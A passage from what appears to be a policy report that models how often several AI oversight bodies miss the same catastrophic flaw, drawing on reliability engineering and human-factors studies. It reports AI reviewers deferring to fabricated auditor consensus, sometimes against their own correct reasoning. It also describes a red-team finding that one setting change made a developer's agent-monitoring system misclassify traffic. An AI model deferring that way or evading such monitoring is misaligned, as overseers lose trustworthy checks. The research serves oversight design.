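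Grouping the developer with the evaluators is realistic because developers decide what access most evaluators get. For example, if a developer tests a model without the web access that the released product will have, and gives evaluators the same version, both will miss a flaw that appears only when the model is online.

There is less evidence for grouping the institute with the regulator. The EU's AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, took part in the safety institutes' joint test of AI agents in July 2025. Adan and colleagues use the office as their example of a body that runs tests others designed. Singapore and the UK led the exercise and built its analysis tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and any regulator that adopted the tools would have the same weakness. But this was a single research exercise and did not decide whether a model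 could be released. California's regulator mostly receives summaries from developers, so it fits better in the developer's group.

The institute may belong there too. Under agreements CAISI signed in May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI may provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements* (2026). The developer prepares those versions, so a mistake in the set-up could mislead the institute as well.

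The next table shows what happens if the 5% cause linked to the developer's set-up affects more bodies. The other two causes and each body's total miss rate of 20% stay the same.

| Bodies affected by the developer's set-up | Joint miss rate of first three | Joint miss rate of all four | Relative cut from institute, joining third | Relative cut from regulator, joining fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
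| Developer, evaluators | 2.4% | 1.5% | 71% | 36% |
| Developer, evaluators, institute | 6.3% | 2.1% | 22% | 67% |
| All four | 6.3% | 6.1% | 22% | 3% |

In the middle row, the regulator is the only body that a faulty set-up cannot mislead, so it becomes the most valuable addition after the first two. To be that valuable, it would have to find 80% of flaws without relying on the developer's version of the model or its account of the tests. A regulator that only reads the developer's summaries is closer to the bottom row, where the regulator adds almost nothing.

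## Flaws that are hard for every body to find

Two oversight bodies can miss the same flaw because it is hard to find, even if they share no tests, tools or information. The AuditBench agent, using chat alone, missed one hidden behaviour in 4 of 64 investigations and another in 47 of 64. Two such agents working separately would both miss the first about 0.4% of the time and the second about 54% of the time. Averaged over the two behaviours, they would both miss about 27% of the time, compared with the 16% obtained by multiplying the agent's average miss rate of 40% by itself.

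### Averaging over easy and hard flaws

The standard model of this effect comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what happens when some inputs are harder to process correctly than others. For each input, they considered the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it.

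In the oversight version of the model, bodies take the place of programs and flaws take the place of inputs. Let m(x) be the probability that a body misses flaw x. If n bodies are equally good and never influence one another, they all miss flaw x with probability m(x)ⁿ. The joint miss rate is the average of this over all flaws:

joint miss rate = E[m(x)ⁿ],

where E stands for the average, with common flaws counting for more than rare ones.

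A single body's miss rate Q is the average of m(x). The product rule, Qⁿ, takes the average first and then raises it to the power n, which gives too low a result unless every flaw is equally hard. For two bodies, the error is exactly the variance of m(x):

E[m(x)²] = Q² + Var[m(x)].

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but if one lands tails, the 60% condition probably holds, which makes tails more likely for the other coin too.

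They prove that failures are independent only if practically every input is equally difficult, so low failure rates don't guarantee independence. In one of their hypothetical cases, the average program fails on only 2 inputs in 10,000, but a majority vote needs 17 programs to get its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

The model is optimistic because it assumes that only the difficulty of the flaw links the bodies' misses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, remark that advocates of separate development might see this condition as an unattainable ideal. The formula also gives an average over all the bodies that might have done the work, so any particular four could do better or worse.

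### An example with the same average miss rate

Suppose that 80% of catastrophic flaws are ordinary and 20% are hard to find, and that each body misses 10% of the ordinary flaws and 60% of the hard ones. Each body then still misses 20% of flaws on average.

Out of 10,000 flaws, the developer misses 800 ordinary ones and 1,200 hard ones. Of those, the evaluators also miss 80 ordinary and 720 hard flaws. The institute then misses 8 and 432 of the remaining flaws, and the regulator misses 1 and 259 of the flaws left after that. The joint miss rate is 8.0% for two bodies, 4.4% for three and 2.6% for four. The rate for four is 16 times what it would be if the bodies were independent.

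The second body cuts the joint miss rate by 60%, the third by 45% and the fourth by 41%. Each later body cuts it by about 40%, because nearly all the remaining flaws are hard and each new body catches 40% of those. Ten bodies would have a joint miss rate of 0.12%, and adding more would keep lowering it toward zero.

The regulator catches 180 flaws that the other three bodies missed, almost three times the 64 it would catch if the bodies failed independently. Far more flaws reach it than under independence, though it catches only half as large a share of them.

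These results assume that one flag is enough to catch a flaw. Eckhardt and Lee studied programs that vote, and showed that adding voters can then make the results worse. If a flaw counted as caught only when most of the bodies flagged it, three bodies in this example would miss 15.2% of flaws and five would miss 14.3%. The rate would start to rise again with seven bodies and approach 20% as more were added, because the majority in a large enough group would almost always outvote the minority that had spotted a hard flaw.

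### A floor or a slow decline

The beta-factor model is a special case of the same average, in which m(x) is 1 for a small fraction c of flaws and q for all the others. The average of m(x)ⁿ is then c + (1 − c)qⁿ. A shared cause that makes every body miss a flaw therefore has the same effect on the joint miss rate as a small class of flaws that none of the bodies can find.

The floor is the share of flaws that every body is certain to miss, meaning m(x) is exactly 1. A flaw that each body misses 99% of the time adds nothing to the floor, but it takes 69 bodies to have an even chance of catching it. Four bodies have only about a 4% chance.

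Data on pairs of bodies cannot show whether the joint miss rate levels off at a floor or keeps falling slowly as bodies are added. In the example, the correlation between two bodies' misses is the variance of m(x) divided by Q(1 − Q), or 0.04/0.16, which is 0.25. A beta-factor model with the same miss rate and correlation has a β of about 0.29. In that model, no body can find 5.9% of flaws, and each body misses 15% of the rest. Both models give a joint miss rate of 8.0% for any two bodies, but they give different rates for larger groups. The table compares them with two other patterns that also have an average miss rate of 20%.

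| Pattern of difficulty | 2 bodies | 3 bodies | 4 bodies | 10 bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws equally hard (independent) | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.00001% |
| Half never missed, half missed 40% of the time | 8.0% | 3.2% | 1.3% | 0.005% |
| 80% missed 10% of the time, 20% missed 60% | 8.0% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 0.12% |
| 5.9% always missed, the rest missed 15% of the time (β = 0.29) | 8.0% | 6.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

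The second and fourth rows show the lowest and highest possible joint miss rates. If four equally good bodies do not influence one another, each misses 20% of flaws, and any given pair both miss 8%, then all four together can miss anywhere from 1.3% to 5.9%. The beta-factor model, in the fourth row, is the worst case. It has the same variance in difficulty as the two rows above it, but concentrates that variance in a few flaws that nobody can find, so even a large group misses them.

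The choice of pattern also determines whether more bodies are worth adding. When 20% of flaws are hard to find, four bodies are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones, and each further body adds about 0.3 to that number. In the beta-factor row, four bodies are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and further bodies add almost nothing.

Only data on three or more bodies can settle the question. Distinguishing a joint miss rate of 2.6% from one of 5.9% with reasonable confidence would require more than 200 known catastrophic flaws that all four bodies had examined. The nine AI judges discussed earlier probably fall between a floor and a slow decline, because the β estimated from pairs of judges was three times the β estimated from errors that all nine made.

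### Bodies that find different flaws hard

The example assumes that the same flaws are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption and let teams work by deliberately different methods. If method A misses flaw x with probability m_A(x) and method B with probability m_B(x), the joint miss rate of one body using each is

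E[m_A(x) m_B(x)] = Q_A Q_B + Cov[m_A(x), m_B(x)].

The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard to find with one method tend to be hard with the other. If they tend to be easy with the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair is less likely to miss a flaw than two independent bodies would be.

Suppose each method still misses 60% of the fifth of flaws that are hard for it and 10% of the rest, but no flaw is hard for both methods. The chance that two bodies both miss a flaw is then 3.0% if they use different methods, compared with 8.0% if they use the same method and 4.0% if their misses are independent. With four bodies, two using each method, the chance that all four miss a flaw is 0.15%, slightly lower than under independence. If each of the four had its own hard fifth, with no overlap, the chance would be 0.05%.

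*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) tested this idea on people looking for faults, which is closer to oversight than writing programs is. The data came from an earlier experiment in which computer science students searched two simulated railway signalling programs, each with eight planted faults. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested how it behaved.

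Depending on the fault, the share of checkers who missed it ranged from 0% to 81%, and the share of testers from 8% to 94%. The two methods also had different weaknesses, as only 15% of checkers missed the fault that 94% of testers missed. The table shows what these miss rates imply for groups of students working separately. The figures for groups of four are new calculations from the published rates for each fault.

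| Group | Share of faults that all miss | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Two testers | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| One checker, one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| Four checkers | 11.4% | 3.3% |
| Four testers | 17.7% | 5.4% |
| Two checkers, two testers | 4.7% | 4.2% |

A checker and a tester together miss slightly fewer faults than they would if their misses were independent. This result holds for only one of the two programs, and it disappears in the group of two checkers and two testers because a few faults were fairly hard for both methods. The advantage of mixing methods is much more robust. Four checkers miss more than twice as many faults as the mixed group, even though the average checker is better than the average tester.

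This experiment could not have revealed a floor, because the researchers chose faults that either method could in principle detect. Nobody can choose the flaws in a frontier model this way.

### Mistakes in separately written programs

The best-known test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million more.

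Even the least reliable program was right on 99% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed. In a preliminary analysis, every fault that several programs shared appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom was not the explanation.

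Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. One common mistake was to compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers.

Another of their explanations is that ordinary testing had already removed most of the mistakes that only one programmer would make, leaving the ones that many people make. The same could happen in AI oversight if a developer fixes the easy flaws during training. The flaws remaining in the finished model would be harder to find on average, and the outside bodies would be more likely to miss the same ones.

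According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

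Most of these failures came from one hard geometry problem. Several conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to compare angles, so some programs gave different results from the reference program in borderline cases. Using different tools and languages did not prevent shared mistakes. The researchers could calculate a correlation for 158 pairs of failing programs written with different tools, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed exactly the same tests.

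Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387.

The published counts also imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. Under the rule used for oversight, a group fails a test only if every member does. On average, one program picked at random fails 157 of these tests, a group of two fails 57, a group of three fails 20 and a group of four fails 7. Each added program cuts the number by about two thirds, so shared failures decline slowly but do not level off.

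However, experiments like these can easily overlook a floor on the failure rate. They count a failure only when a program disagrees with a trusted reference program. If every program and the reference made the same mistake, nobody would see it. Knight and Leveson thought this possible but very unlikely in their case, since their reference program had already been through several million tests. Oversight bodies have no such reference for catastrophic flaws.

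### Problems that 67 models all got wrong

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 open-ended maths problems to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted by a statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models.

The 5.2% is only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Some of the 17 could have a wrong official answer, which would make every correct model look wrong. The excess was larger for bigger groups of models. Chen compared random groups with a simpler prediction, also based on pairs, and found no excess for two models but 2.5 times as many joint failures as predicted for all 67. Predictions from pairs may therefore be less misleading for four bodies than the headline figures suggest.

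Chen attributes the excess to a class of problems that no model can solve, which would set a floor on the failure rate. But if 67 models each independently got a problem wrong 99% of the time, they would still all fail on it about half the time, so the data cannot distinguish impossible problems from extremely hard ones.

When models answered 79 graduate-level science questions by choosing from a list, they never all got the same question wrong. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on 10 of them (12.7%). Multiple-choice tests, such as the one on Colombian law, therefore probably understate how often oversight bodies would all miss the same flaw.

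### Hard flaws and a shared cause together

Real oversight bodies probably face both hard flaws and shared causes. Suppose that 2% of flaws are invisible to all four bodies, and that each body misses 60% of another 18% and 9% of the remaining 80%. Each body still misses 20% of flaws overall, and the invisible flaws make up a tenth of those misses, so β is still 0.1. But all four bodies miss 4.3% of flaws, about twice the 2.1% that the beta-factor model gives for the same β.

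The fourth body also helps more than in the beta-factor model. It cuts the joint miss rate by 27% instead of 19%, and out of 10,000 flaws it catches 161 that the others missed, instead of 50. More bodies would keep helping until the joint miss rate neared its floor of 2%. With ten bodies, it would be 2.1%.

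## Bodies that rely on one another's checks

Oversight bodies know about one another, which the calculations so far leave out. A safety institute that has seen the developer's clean test results may search less thoroughly. The developer may also test less because it expects the institute to catch whatever it misses. The joint miss rate can go up if the existing bodies check less carefully when a new one joins. If only the newest body relies on the others, it may add very little, but it cannot raise the joint miss rate, because the others still catch everything they caught before.

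### Relying on the previous checker

Nuclear engineers have modelled reliance on an earlier check since 1983, when Swain and Guttmann published a handbook on human error in power plants. Their method is called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine its equations into one formula. If the previous checker has missed something, the chance that the next one misses it too is

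a + (1 − a)k,

where k is the next checker's miss rate when working independently and a is the degree of dependence. It is as if the second checker copied the first one's verdict a fraction a of the time and otherwise checked properly. Between zero and complete dependence, THERP has three levels, with a at 5%, 14.3% (one seventh) or 50%. The table applies them to the reference case, so k is 20%.

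| Dependence | a | Miss rate after a previous miss | Joint miss rate, 2 bodies | 3 bodies | 4 bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 20% | 4.0% | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Low | 5% | 24% | 4.8% | 1.15% | 0.28% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 31% | 6.3% | 1.98% | 0.62% |
| High | 50% | 60% | 12.0% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Each added body cuts the joint miss rate by the same proportion, because the THERP formula takes into account only the previous body. Under high dependence, for example, each one cuts the rate by 40%. The rate keeps falling toward zero as bodies are added, so it ends up lower than in the beta-factor model. At a β of 0.1, a second body misses 27% of the flaws the first one missed, which corresponds to an a of about 8%. With that a, four bodies in a THERP chain have a joint miss rate of 0.37%, compared with 2.11% in the beta-factor model.

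A later method, SPAR-H, partly corrects for this by raising the level of dependence as failures accumulate. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) explains that, in a series of checkers, a third error in a row has at least moderate dependence and a fourth at least high. If the second error has low dependence, the joint miss rate of four bodies is 0.91%, and the second, third and fourth bodies cut the remaining miss rate by 76%, 69% and 40% respectively.

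Whaley and Kelly restrict this rule to checkers who look over the operator's shoulder, especially if the two know and trust each other. For larger tasks, they advise analysts to assume dependence only for a compelling reason, such as a mistaken view of the situation that persists from one action to the next. New information can break that dependence. In one incident at a shut-down reactor, a valve stuck open and about 2,000 gallons of cooling water drained before the operators stopped the leak. Analysts asked whether the operators, if they had missed the leak, would also have failed to replace the water in time. Whaley and Kelly judged the two failures independent because alarms and pump problems would have forced the operators to reconsider.

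A flaw in an AI model may give no such warning before release. An institute that starts from the developer's account of which dangers matter could therefore overlook the same dangers as the developer throughout its tests. Different staff do not guarantee independence either. Whaley and Kelly note that a mistaken view can spread from one crew to another through a shared organisational culture.

### How strong the dependence is

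Swain and Guttmann assumed their values for a without measuring them, and their handbook recommended revising the values when data became available. Engineers have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park tried to estimate a from the errors student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. For each pair of steps, they counted how often students who failed the first also failed the second.

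Yang and Park's eight published examples give values of a from 20% to 100%. Each value rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 runs, and the examples include no pair without a joint failure, for which a would have been zero. Yang and Park also took k from another method instead of measuring it. The same student performed both steps, so the results are weak evidence about two separate organisations. They are a reason to doubt the 5% figure for low dependence, but not a good basis for replacing it.

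An experiment on quality control allows a better estimate. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some of the students worked after a robot that had apparently inspected the boards and marked the defects it found. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students who worked after the robot missed 34% of those five, compared with 15% for students who worked alone. Solving the THERP formula with these two rates gives an a of 22%, between moderate and high dependence. Both groups faced the same five defects, so the difference cannot be due to some defects being harder to find.

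The students who followed the robot spent as long searching as the others and covered almost as much of each board. The researchers suggest that these students paid less attention as they searched. If the same happens in AI oversight, no one will be able to tell from the hours an evaluator spends on a model whether the evaluator relied on someone else's clean result.

### Experiments on shared monitoring

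Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because it is shared with others. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested for it with a simulated chemical plant. Each of the 36 participants had three tasks, including checking an automated system's decisions against the raw data. Some worked alone, while the others believed that a partner was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

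Out of 144 decisions, people working alone left 22% unchecked and people with a partner left 41% unchecked. In the pairs, 13% of decisions were checked by neither partner, which was not significantly better than the 22% for one person alone. Two people checking independently, each as carefully as the solo workers, would have left only about 5% unchecked. Solo workers also checked slightly more as the session went on, while those with partners checked slightly less. The automation never failed in this experiment, so it measured how much people checked rather than how many failures they missed.

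In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the task of monitoring an automated system each found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and a team of two did no better than one person. This drop disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance, and teams then did better than individuals.

Oversight bodies usually work one after another, often with some knowledge of earlier results. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested that arrangement in two experiments modelled on breast cancer screening. In each, participants searched images for rare targets, with about 20 working alone and 40 in pairs, as first or second inspector. When second inspectors could not see the first inspector's marks, neither inspector reduced their effort. When they could see the marks, they searched for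 significantly less time than the first inspectors but did not find significantly fewer targets. In both experiments, the pairs found more targets than people working alone.

How carefully a second person checks also depends on the quality of the first check. Cymek describes a study in which the second person to check a document spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. In a simulated inspection of copper parts, the first inspector found only 66% of the defects, and second inspectors who were told to expect a highly experienced colleague were no less careful than the rest. Other bodies may therefore relax most when clean results come from a developer with a good safety record.

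Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Some studies of mammograms find that two readers detect slightly more cancers than one, while others find no difference. A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors in giving medication, according to Human Reliability (2024). These results don't prove that the second checker made less effort, because two careful people can both miss something that is hard to see.

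### Sagan's argument and the replies to it

After the attacks of September 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out his three reasons:

- An added component can introduce a fault that disables the whole system. An extra aircraft engine is one more engine that could catch fire, and an extra guard is one more person who could be working for the attackers.
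- Guards may do less because they expect others to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking.
- People may take greater risks because they feel better protected, which he calls overcompensation.

All three have counterparts in AI oversight. Giving an evaluator access to a model's weights creates another place from which someone could steal them, and the joint miss rate does not include that harm. Shirking raises miss rates. Overcompensation could lead a developer to release riskier models because more bodies have checked them, so that more flaws reach the checks.

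Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends on this assumption. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95, larger groups do much better. The table gives the chance that every guard fails under each assumption, if guards otherwise fail independently.

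| Guards | No shirking | Multiply by 0.95 | Multiply by 0.85 | Subtract 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 8.3% | 13.1% | 16.0% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.4% | 9.6% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 8.5% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 44.4% |

In Sagan's version, the third guard does slight harm and a fourth cancels nearly all the benefit of having more than one. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ many guards and their managers evidently don't believe that effectiveness falls to zero with six guards. But he points out that no public data show how strong shirking is.

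Bunn also argues that adding guards can make each one *more* effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if there were more of them. Similarly, an AI developer might test more carefully because it doesn't want an institute to find an embarrassing flaw. Cymek lists similar effects from psychology. For example, team members may compete when their individual contributions can be identified, or work harder to make up for a weak colleague.

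According to Ghaffarzadegan, other critics included Yellman, who thought Sagan had overemphasised the dangers of redundancy, and Apostolakis, who doubted that extra guards count as redundancy at all, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. Ghaffarzadegan's own simulation partly supports Sagan. In it, insider threats made security worse as the guard force grew, while shirking mainly wasted effort and worsened the insider problem.

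Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives shirking from incentives instead of assuming how strong it is. Each member of a team chooses how much effort to put into finding an error, and all of them face the same penalty if everyone misses it. Adding members always makes each one less careful, because the others will probably catch the error. Whether the team as a whole gets worse depends on how much more effort a member needs to lower their miss rate further. If halving it from 40% to 20% takes as much effort as halving it from 20% to 10%, the loss of care exactly cancels the benefit of extra checkers. One checker with a miss rate of 20% would then do as well as two with 45% each or four with 67% each. Adding checkers helps only if each further halving takes more effort than the last. That is plausible for AI testing, where the easiest flaws to find probably take much less work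 than the rest.

### When a fourth body stops helping

In the reference case, three independent bodies together miss 0.8% of flaws. Suppose that adding a fourth makes all four less careful. Once each body's miss rate reaches 30%, the fourth adds no benefit, because the four together also miss about 0.8% of flaws (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008).

When a shared cause can make every body miss a risk, the bodies can relax their checks much less before the benefit of adding a fourth is lost. If β stays at 0.1 while every body becomes laxer, that benefit is gone once each miss rate reaches 23.8%. At a β of 0.2, the limit is 21.7%. The margin is small because a fourth body removes few of the remaining misses, while the floor, βQ, rises in proportion to the miss rate.

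Holding β constant assumes that shared misses and each body's own misses rise by the same proportion. The next table compares this assumption with two others. Each figure is how high the miss rate must rise from 20% for the fourth body to stop lowering the joint miss rate.

| β before the fourth body joins | Only each body's own misses rise | Both kinds rise in proportion | Only shared misses rise |
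|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 20.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.5% | 23.8% | 20.4% |
| 0.2 | 29.0% | 21.7% | 20.3% |

How bodies rely on one another therefore matters more than how much they do. If they run fewer tests of their own, they mostly add separate misses, and the fourth body remains useful until those misses are much more common. If they replace their own tests with another body's, they add shared misses. At a β of 0.1, the fourth body's benefit is gone if the share of flaws with the shared cause rises from 2% to 2.5%. Each body's miss rate would rise by less than half a percentage point, which would be almost impossible to notice by examining the bodies one at a time.

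The laboratory effects are large by comparison. If a body that normally catches 80% of flaws found 25% fewer because it shared the work, it would catch 60%, and its 40% miss rate would exceed every limit in the table. But that experiment compared working alone with working in a pair. Adding a fourth body to three probably changes behaviour less, and the assumed 20% miss rate may already include some reliance among the first three.

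Adding a body reduces the joint miss rate more if it leads the bodies to put in extra effort. If a fourth body's arrival lowered every body's miss rate from 20% to 18% and β stayed at 0.1, the joint miss rate would fall by 28%, compared with 19% if the individual rates stayed at 20%.

At a β of 0.1, developers would cancel the benefit of a fourth body if they responded to the extra check by releasing 23% more models with catastrophic flaws. If the bodies were independent, developers would have to release five times as many of these models as before to cancel it.

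### Reliance in AI oversight

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether AI models defer to other AI reviewers. They gave three models problems to solve and told them that other AI auditors had agreed on an answer, which was always wrong. With two such auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 43% on a set of general-assistant tasks and from 100% to 23% on coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never deferred. Sometimes a model worked out the right answer in its written reasoning and then gave the wrong one. Models deferred more when the supposed auditors came from their own model family.

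These models are no longer the newest, and being shown a unanimous wrong answer is a harsher test than being shown a report that found nothing. But the test resembles the situation that determines the joint miss rate, where the earlier reviewers have already missed the flaw. If an oversight body passes one AI reviewer's verdict to the next, later reviewers could repeat the first one's miss.

The oversight bodies also use one another's results, as when California's regulator receives developers' summaries of their own tests. Such arrangements allow one body to rely on another's checks, but they are not evidence that anyone searches less carefully as a result. The organisers of an auditing game could test this by giving half of the teams a clean report from an earlier auditor and comparing how often each half found the planted flaw.

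## Adding a body compared with other ways to cut the joint miss rate

Suppose a government already has three oversight bodies and can afford one improvement. Suppose also that each body misses 20% of flaws and β is 0.1, so the shared cause is present for 2% of flaws and 2.61% get past all three bodies. The government could add a fourth body, improve the three it has, or reduce what they share. The table compares five options using the beta-factor formula and assumed inputs. The last column repeats the comparison for a β of 0.2, where three bodies start from a joint miss rate of 4.44%.

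| Option | Joint miss rate at β = 0.1 | Relative cut at β = 0.1 | Relative cut at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve one body's miss rate, with the same shared cause | 2.27% | 13% | 6% |
| Add a fourth body exposed to the shared cause | 2.11% | 19% | 8% |
| Halve β | 1.70% | 35% | 41% |
| Halve every body's miss rate, with the same β | 1.07% | 59% | 54% |
| Add a fourth body outside the shared cause | 0.52% | 80% | 80% |

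The first two options do not address the shared cause, and their benefit falls by more than half when β doubles. Even a fourth body that missed risks only when the shared cause was present would cut the joint miss rate by just 23%, to the 2% floor.

The 59% cut from halving every body's miss rate assumes that shared misses halve too. If better testing removed only the misses each body makes by itself, the cut would be 21%, slightly more than from adding an exposed body. The 35% cut from halving β is slightly too low because the formula holds each body's total miss rate at 20%, so separate misses replace the shared ones that are removed. A reform that halved the shared misses and left the others unchanged would cut the joint miss rate by 38%.

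### How good an outside body has to be

Out of 10,000 flaws, 261 get past the first three bodies. A fourth body exposed to the shared cause catches 50 of them and leaves 211. A body outside the shared cause, with a miss rate of m, leaves m × 261. The two are equally useful when

m × 2.61% = 2.11%, and therefore m = 0.81.

An outside body that misses 81% of flaws therefore cuts the joint miss rate as much as an exposed body that misses 20%, because the exposed body cannot catch 200 of the 261 remaining flaws, while the outside body could catch any of them. The outside body's break-even miss rate is 67% at a β of 0.05, 92% at 0.2 and 96% at 0.3.

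The benefit of adding the outside body depends on how many of those 261 flaws it catches. The calculation assumes that it misses them at the same rate as other flaws. But a body that found only obvious flaws might miss 81% of all flaws and catch none of the 261, while a small team looking for one kind of danger that the other bodies couldn't test for might miss 95% of all flaws and still catch more than 50 of the 261.

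### Separate tests, access and funding

The US government's classified benchmark of cyber capabilities is the closest thing to a separately built test. Developers cannot easily train a model on it, and it may not have the same gaps as the public test sets. But an added body could still miss most catastrophic flaws for the same reason as the others unless the government built similar tests for biological weapons and loss of control, without starting from the developers' own lists of dangers.

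Separate tests can have their own blind spots. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the benchmark's standards and decides which models meet them, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money.

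Access is harder to separate, because the developer holds the model until release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how much an outside check can depend on the developer. The reviewers, from the evaluator METR, worked solely from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but a reviewer who has only the developer's report will find it hard to notice what the developer overlooked. METR expects different terms in future.

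Embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, offer a way around this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first one, in which one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so it was much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

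The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. For this to count as separate access, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give evaluators any information they request unless the developers have a specific reason to refuse and state it. Evaluators would keep editorial control of their reports, and developers could redact only sensitive information.

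Current practice falls short of that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had occurred, but another oversight body relying on the public version could not check the reasoning.

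Separate funding removes one reason for an auditor to go easy on a developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay for audits from an opt-in industry fee and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers would no longer choose their own. But an independently funded auditor can still use the same tests as everyone else and see only what the developer shows it. For example, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic supplied the access and could edit the summary.

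A new body is therefore more likely to escape part of the shared cause than all of it. Suppose that half of the shared misses come from common tests and half from the developer's control of access, and that the two never affect the same flaw. A fourth body that built its own tests but depended on the developer for access would lower the joint miss rate to 1.31%. That is a cut of 50%, which is well short of 80% but more than two and a half times the cut from a fully exposed body. A partial version of the last of the five options in the table looks like the best realistic aim for a new body.

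Existing bodies could improve sooner if they had more time and better access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with only one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities, and lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Access to a model's internal workings can also reveal dangers that its outputs do not. If the bodies now miss the same flaws because they all see only outputs, such access could reduce shared misses as well as separate ones.

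### Time and money

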